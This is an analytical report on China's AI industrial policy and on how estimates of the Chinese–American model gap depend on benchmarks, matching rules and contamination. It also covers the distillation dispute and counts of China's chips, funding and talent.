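The AI+ opinions and the Five-Year Plan both promise more state money, but neither gives a total for AI. The opinions call for "patient capital", investment that can wait years for a return. The Five-Year Plan adds a national venture capital fund and larger tax deductions for research, and says the government will explore prizes and subsidies paid only after companies deliver results. State policy also works through bank loans, though these cover far more than AI. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks planned to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent.

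The largest reported subsidies are for chips. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans to give semiconductor companies up to 500 billion yuan in additional support. Charles Sun, writing in the DigiChina forum, cites reports that energy subsidies have cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Both figures come from press reports, not published budgets.

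Local governments issue computing vouchers to help smaller companies rent computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* found such schemes in places including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Shandong, where local governments cover up to 80 percent of the rental fee. The NDRC said in August 2025 that it would continue to issue vouchers, according to the South China Morning Post.

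Pilot bases are meant to help companies move AI from demonstrations to regular use. They give companies access to computing power, data and realistic test conditions, then turn what works into industry standards. In the eastern city of Jinan, for example, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects there. Regulators also set up areas where companies can test products that existing laws were not written for. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California credits this approach with helping driverless taxis spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six American cities that allowed commercial services.

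Companies have a reason to adapt early because the government buys domestic technology, and the planners want agencies to buy computing services too. Sun says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final because public contracts already required it in practice. In his view, the state makes the choices it prefers cheaper and seldom tells companies which model to build or which chip to use.

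### Results and waste by late 2026

Official figures suggest rapid progress. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that China had over 30 national pilot bases and that the NDRC put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries at more than 80 percent. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports an NDRC count of more than 10,000 advanced smart factories. In Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026), an MIIT vice minister said that China had 2,185 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second) of AI computing capacity at the end of June and that it had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards.

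The 2027 target concerns devices and agents, while the NDRC's 80 percent figure concerns industries, so the figure does not show that the target has been met early. Xinhua also does not explain which industries count or how much use qualifies. A factory with one AI camera checking for defects could be in the same category as one that has reorganised its whole production line. Older evidence gives some reason for caution. Trivium China cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5 percent of executives at state-owned companies, which the government wants to lead the adoption of AI, said that their digital transformation was meeting expectations.

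Despite the headline figures, some Chinese officials and researchers are cautious. Yang Chao, who works at the State Council's research centre, told China Daily that manufacturers' main obstacles were costs, varied production conditions and strict requirements for data and reliability, and that the limits of the models mattered less. He also said that AI's contribution to growth would depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, GDP could rise because China is building data centres, before AI has made the rest of the economy more productive. Arcesati suggests judging success by output per worker in each industry, which would be a better measure than the number of robots.

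Local governments have built too many data centres in the wrong places, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium. She told DigiChina that they raced to meet regional and national targets, often with little regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid, though she gives no figure for idle capacity. She thinks the Five-Year Plan's call for "orderly construction" is meant to return control over location to the central government. Schaefer also sees waste in how state-owned companies and government agencies have usually run their own data centres instead of renting from large cloud providers. This has left many small, scattered sites competing for scarce chips. She cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States.

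The AI+ opinions created a similar temptation because they gave every province the same six fields. Within days of their publication, NDRC official Zhang Kailin warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion," the South China Morning Post reported. In December 2026, Xinhua was still quoting an economist's warning against jumping on the bandwagon in education, health care and public administration. Arcesati observes that many of the local governments joining in are short of cash and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

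### Growth, dominance or several bets

Trivium China thinks AI+ is meant to keep the economy growing while the workforce shrinks. About 22 percent of Chinese people are over 60, and forecasters expect 32.5 percent by 2035. The leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 percent until then, so more of it has to come from efficiency. Trivium bases its reading on the opening of the AI+ opinions, where the State Council promises a leap in productive forces, and on an NDRC explainer that presents AI as a new path to total factor productivity. Arcesati also sees productivity as a central aim, though she thinks the leadership treats AI as a cure for too many problems. The first chapter of the Five-Year Plan, where the planners list demographic change and sluggish demand among China's difficulties, supports both views.

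That chapter also shows why the productivity programme could go wrong. The planners worry about pressure on employment and incomes, and an economy can be short of care workers and still have too few jobs for graduates. The State Council therefore wants agents in jobs that are hard to fill, and investment in fields that create work. Singer says in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China might be the first country to have to deal with AI's effects on its labour market. Efficient factories also add to supply, which the planners say already exceeds demand. Trivium thinks this is partly why the opinions cover consumer products, since the gains in science and industry will take years and the government needs households to spend more in the meantime.

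Other passages fit a bid for industrial dominance. Under the five-year plan, China is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and lead or co-lead the world in more fields. Arcesati writes that Xi "wants it all": new industries, self-sufficiency in chips and an upgraded manufacturing base. Chorzempa points to the plan's military metaphors, but he finds striking similarities with the US government's AI Action Plan, whose stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The passages on chips don't show whether China seeks dominance, because a country that feared being cut off from foreign chips would also try to make its own.

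A third group of analysts thinks China is spreading its investments widely. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this with an American obsession with AGI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes narrower Chinese investments across manufacturing and consumer products, made partly to avoid a bubble. The Five-Year Plan's long list of future industries supports this reading, as does the NDRC's choice of six emerging "pillar industries", including chips, aerospace and biomedicine. The NDRC expects their combined output to grow from nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 trillion in 2030. The AI+ opinions do not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan contains only a phrase about exploring paths towards general AI.

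Triolo describes AI's role in the plan as "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation", which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is one bet among many. The planners want AI used in almost every industry they hope to develop, but they have not made growth depend on one kind of AI system. Their priorities may also differ from those of the companies that build the models. DeepSeek, for example, has said clearly that it intends to pursue AGI.

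## How far are Chinese models behind the American frontier?

Estimates from 2026 of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones range from almost nothing to eight months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, called the gap "effectively closed". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026 was about eight months behind. The models in these studies came out within months of one another, and most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and the rules for converting scores into months.

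### Three estimates and their arithmetic

Stanford compared American and Chinese models using ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top-rated American model had 1,503 points and the top-rated Chinese model had 1,464, which Stanford called a 2.7 percent gap.

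That percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, and it means very little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent, though the models would be no different. The difference in points is meaningful because it determines the higher-rated model's expected share of wins, which here is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent. Voters therefore preferred the American model only slightly more often than the Chinese one. This result does reflect everyday use, but both models can answer most everyday questions well, so the American model could still have a large lead on hard tasks.

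From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. To build the index, Epoch AI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and puts all the models on one scale. For each day, it measured the lag by finding the last day on which the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April.

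CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and reported them on a scale where a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten.

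DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equal to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It did commit to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. But the result also depends on the weighting. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so a single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as all the mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent on the abstract reasoning benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent, while the two models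 were nearly level in mathematics.

### How a matching rule turned seven months into four

In another estimate, published in 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. This is close to a comparison between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. A reader who compares this figure with the earlier estimate of seven months could conclude that China made up three months in half a year.

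The scores don't support that conclusion. Over the same period the average gap on the index was eight points. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that OpenAI's models had been improving by about 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI itself compared the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

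Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months because it used a lenient definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This low threshold matches open models to later frontier models, which shortens the lag. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

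Most of the remaining month probably comes from the frontier moving in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 153.5. The strict rule measures its lag from the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which gives five months. A smooth trend line would have passed 151.6 some weeks earlier, giving a longer lag. Under the 5 percent rule, Kimi K2.6 might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro too, which would make its lag shorter than five months.

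Epoch AI's lenient rule is a reasonable way to find the newest American model that a Chinese model is not clearly worse than. It is less suitable for deciding whether the United States could pause for three months and keep its lead, because it treats models as equal even when the evidence suggests one is better. For that decision, six or seven months is the better estimate of the gap from the same data.

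### Public tests, private tests and ceilings

Training a model on a benchmark's questions, or on close copies of them, raises its score without making it more capable. Researchers call this contamination. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both around two months old, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the two estimates probably differed because of the choice of benchmarks rather than false reporting.

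| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 78% |

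DeepSeek's model did far worse on both tests that its developers could not have seen in full. That is consistent with contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, but the gap is even wider on the hacking challenges, which are public. Another explanation is that some public tests are too easy to separate strong models. If two models both score 96 percent on a mathematics contest, we can't tell from their scores which is better. Because the private tests are also harder, CAISI's results cannot fully separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

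Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, made a similar claim in June 2026, placing the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark. Epoch AI likewise cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may work harder to raise public scores. However, outsiders have to trust whoever runs a private test, and CAISI both wrote and runs PortBench.

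Replacing old tests also makes it harder to track progress over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits the models of a particular era and that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set. A test that distinguished between the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026, so a long trend line has to combine tests that measure different things.

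### Uneven skills

The lag can also vary widely from one skill to another. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 found it ahead of every other model at building attractive web pages. It was also level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the best public American model, at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

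Kimi K3's weakest results were in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

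Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A list with more mathematics and cybersecurity tests would have put the model further behind.

### Longer reasoning and unreleased models

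Models usually do better if they can reason at length before answering, so scores depend partly on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a profile by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, reports that Moonshot AI's newest model produced 150 million tokens, or pieces of text, while taking the ten tests in the company's Intelligence Index. The median for comparable models was 87 million. A score alone does not reflect these extra tokens, which matter more to a country short of advanced chips. CAISI limited how many tokens a model could use on its software and hacking tests, which makes comparisons fairer but may cut off a model that needs more tokens to finish a task.

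A model that uses many tokens can still be cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A customer who needs only that level of ability may reasonably choose the Chinese model, even though it is months behind the frontier.

Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since at least 24 February. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. In scaling01's view, American companies were holding back their strongest systems in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty about models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Chinese companies presumably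 have unreleased models as well, so adding a few months to every estimate would not fix the problem.

The government tests come a little closer to measuring the hidden frontier. When CAISI and its British partner compared hacking skills, they ran the American models with some of the companies' safeguards switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so the results reflect what American laboratories can build. The gap between publicly available models may be smaller.

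### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek against the newest American models

The strongest Chinese model has changed several times. In November 2025, CAISI judged it to be Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the strongest in April 2026, GLM-5.2 had overtaken it by June, and Kimi K3 took the lead in July. An estimate of the gap based on one company's model can therefore go out of date when a rival releases a stronger one.

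CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In hacking, it judged the model equal to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which implies a lag of four months. China had probably gained some ground since DeepSeek V4 Pro, but part of the improvement may come from a change in the tests. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 covered four fields and left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly.

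Kimi K3 is the clearest example of how much the estimated gap depends on the method. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the analyst scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Using a provisional score for the Epoch index, the same analyst put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months behind by fitted trend lines. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, got 95 days, or about three months, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a newer scale designed for comparisons over time.

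| Chinese model | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Tests in four fields | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (provisional) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
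| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December | Raschka |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched on 23 October, briefly seemed to have caught up with the American frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported a score of 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it also overtook DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi.

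*刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, celebrated the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro but acknowledged that in the months before, American companies had almost monopolised the top ten and people had been asking whether Chinese models were falling behind. The launch cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the index from 12 points to three. The article also warned that larger models such as Fable often show more insight in real work than their scores suggest.

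The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on the Progress Index around 1 September. The Chinese model was therefore 52 days behind when it went on sale in October, 64 when Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November, and 93 on 3 December, although the model itself had not changed. A lag grows by one day every day until the next Chinese advance, so reports written at a launch usually give a shorter lag than averages over several months.

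By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading American model on that index, with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the Chinese model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the separate Intelligence Index, with a score of 46 or 47. That score is unconfirmed, and it is hard to reconcile with the 55 the model scored in October unless Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Raschka avoided using the Intelligence Index to compare models over time because its tests change between versions.

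Three months is probably too low an estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index but about five or six months behind on the broader Epoch index. If the newer model follows the same pattern, a rough estimate from this one precedent is that it was perhaps four to six months behind the best released American model in early December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some support, with data from between the two launches. On 1 September, open models were five points behind closed models on the Epoch index, or about four months at 14 points a year. Mozilla also compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete, measured by how long a person would take, and found a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and has a reason to welcome a small gap, but the two methods gave similar results.

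Estimates for hacking are in a similar range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, named GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's new model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot AI may be able to build a model that is better at hacking, because Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

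China leads in open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index when it came out on 1 December, a level the best closed American models had reached 175 days earlier.

### Will the gap close?

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A policymaker may care more about how long China will need to reach today's American level, which can be longer if the frontier is speeding up. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the estimated general ability of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months.

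Projections of who will lead are even less reliable. scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on the Epoch index. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If these rates continued, open models would also overtake closed ones. These forecasts extend short trends measured on different scales, and a single strong release from either country could change them.

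### The distillation dispute

The disagreement about the future is partly about how Chinese companies have kept up, including through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers use distillation widely and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced large-scale distillation to Chinese laboratories.

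The accusation became much broader in September 2026, when three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). Their defence disputes that the practice is wrong but doesn't establish how much of it Chinese companies do.

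Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much distillation helps. An unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American account supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

The public evidence of heavy distillation is indirect. Since the autumn of 2025, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American laboratories with more computing power. Heavy distillation could produce this pattern, but scaling01 lists other explanations. Laboratories that are behind have an easier task, because the leaders show which directions work. The index also rewards skills that developers can train for directly, and an analyst who picks the two fastest-improving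 Chinese laboratories will find fast improvement.

Uneven skills are another possible sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, so anyone copying the answers would collect few good examples. But a model trained mainly for coding and office work could show the same pattern without any copying.

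How long the American lead would last depends partly on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, they would fall further behind when American companies cut off access or stopped releasing their best models, and they would find it hard to overtake the models they learn from. If little of it does, neither step would extend the lead by much.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3, but its score on the Intelligence Index rose by 11 points in three months. Moonshot AI credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A laboratory can judge those results with its own automatic tests or with a stronger American model, and scaling01 would count the second method as a form of distillation. The improvement therefore does not show whether Moonshot AI relied on distillation.

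## What do chips, money, talent and adoption show about China's position?

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leading American models with far less computing power and private funding. Ranking countries by resources therefore gives quite different results from ranking them by their models, and the resource ranking depends heavily on what the researcher counts.

### An early index

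Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report for GovAI included an AI Potential Index, which estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He divided AI development into four drivers and looked for figures that showed each country's share of the world total. He averaged the figures when he had several for a driver, then took the unweighted average of the four drivers to get the index.

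| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial ecosystem | AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
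| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

Equal weighting was only a starting assumption. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, believed China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. Doubling the weight of data raises China's score only to 18 and lowers the US score to 27. The two countries would tie only if data counted about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers. Ding put this figure at "over four times".

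The choice of figures can affect a country's score more than the weights. Chinese companies received 11.3 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017. If Ding had used the 2016 figure, China's score would have been 14. Some of his measures are also dated. He used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data because he could not find comparable American data figures, but that number is a poor guide to the amount of text and code available for training language models.

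Later indices use many more indicators. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, combines dozens and lets users set the weights. More indicators do not help if they measure the wrong thing, and counts of patents and papers are the usual example. Such counts give a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough and miss whatever a company keeps secret. China overtook the United States in AI patents and in articles on deep learning in 2014, according to figures Ding cites, but American and British research was still more influential when measured by citations.

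### Counting China's computing power

Researchers can now measure hardware more directly by counting AI chips. Because chips differ so much, they convert each count into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. This measure ignores memory and software. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it is arguably better for running trained models.

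That example comes from ChinaTalk's article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips Chinese companies get by every route, roughly to the end of 2025.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
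| Renting through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their figures beforehand, but the second warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

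A total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be about 14 percent of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Other estimates of China's share are lower, mostly because they leave out some of these routes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share at just over 5 percent, counting only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers owned and excluding smuggled and rented ones. A later count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production, found that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to China and 72 percent to the United States.

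Official Chinese figures are closer to these estimates than they first appear. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at that precision. If MIIT used the same measure for its June 2026 figure of 2,185 exaflops, China had the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips physically in China half a year earlier was 1.8 million.

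By contrast, King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* gives China 400,000 petaflops in mid-2025, which would rank it seventh in the world, below India. That equals about 400,000 H100s, less than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips alone. The figure probably covers only data centres that outsiders had identified. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used data on verified Chinese systems, treated their totals as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

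### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Estimates of chip smuggling rely on cases that police and journalists have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up allegations involving nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowered this total to account for false reports and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

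The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from about 10 to 80 percent, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 percent as at 80 percent. A single new case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

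Rented computing power is even harder to estimate because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) used reported deals to set a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents. The upper limit, nine million, is all the computing power left for rent after subtracting what American laboratories and other known users take. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

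ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use this rented capacity for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Carnegie's account is more convincing, because the distance between a company and its data centre matters less for training than the connections between the chips inside the data centre.

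Huawei is the largest Chinese producer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, which will be much more powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead. Epoch AI estimates that another 510,000 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and that the Chinese supply supports only 240,000. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

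Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this comparison does not show whether Huawei can supply China. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are projected to supply 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a million of them made abroad, against demand for more than five million. The figures are second-hand and count weak and strong chips equally, but they suggest a serious shortage.

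### Money

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures count money that outside investors put into AI companies but exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue, which is a large omission for China. China Money Network reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could together spend about $104 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than eight times Stanford's figure for China, though some of this will not be for AI.

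Stanford's figure also leaves out state money. Local governments and state-owned companies run "guidance funds", which invest public money in favoured industries. Ding counted 911 of them in 2018 and noted that none had yet successfully sold a stake, so their spending is a poor measure of what they achieve. The reported subsidies for chip companies would not count as private investment either.

However, China would still be behind if the comparison included companies' own spending in both countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle also pay for much of their computing power themselves, and Epoch AI estimates that the five held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 23-to-one ratio is a reasonable comparison of funding for AI start-ups, but it overstates the gap in total spending by an unknown amount.

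Estimates of start-up funding can vary widely. For the years before 2018, Ding found one report that American AI companies received 6.6 times as much funding as Chinese ones and another that put the ratio at only 1.5. On revenue, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Talent and electricity

Counts of AI talent depend on who is included. Ding's index used a Tencent study of people working at AI companies, which found about 39,200 experts in China and 78,700 in the United States. About half of the American experts had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of the Chinese. A report from China's human resources ministry described a shortage of five million "AI talents", over a hundred times the number of experts the Tencent study found in China. The ministry must have counted a much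 broader group, including people who can apply AI in ordinary companies.

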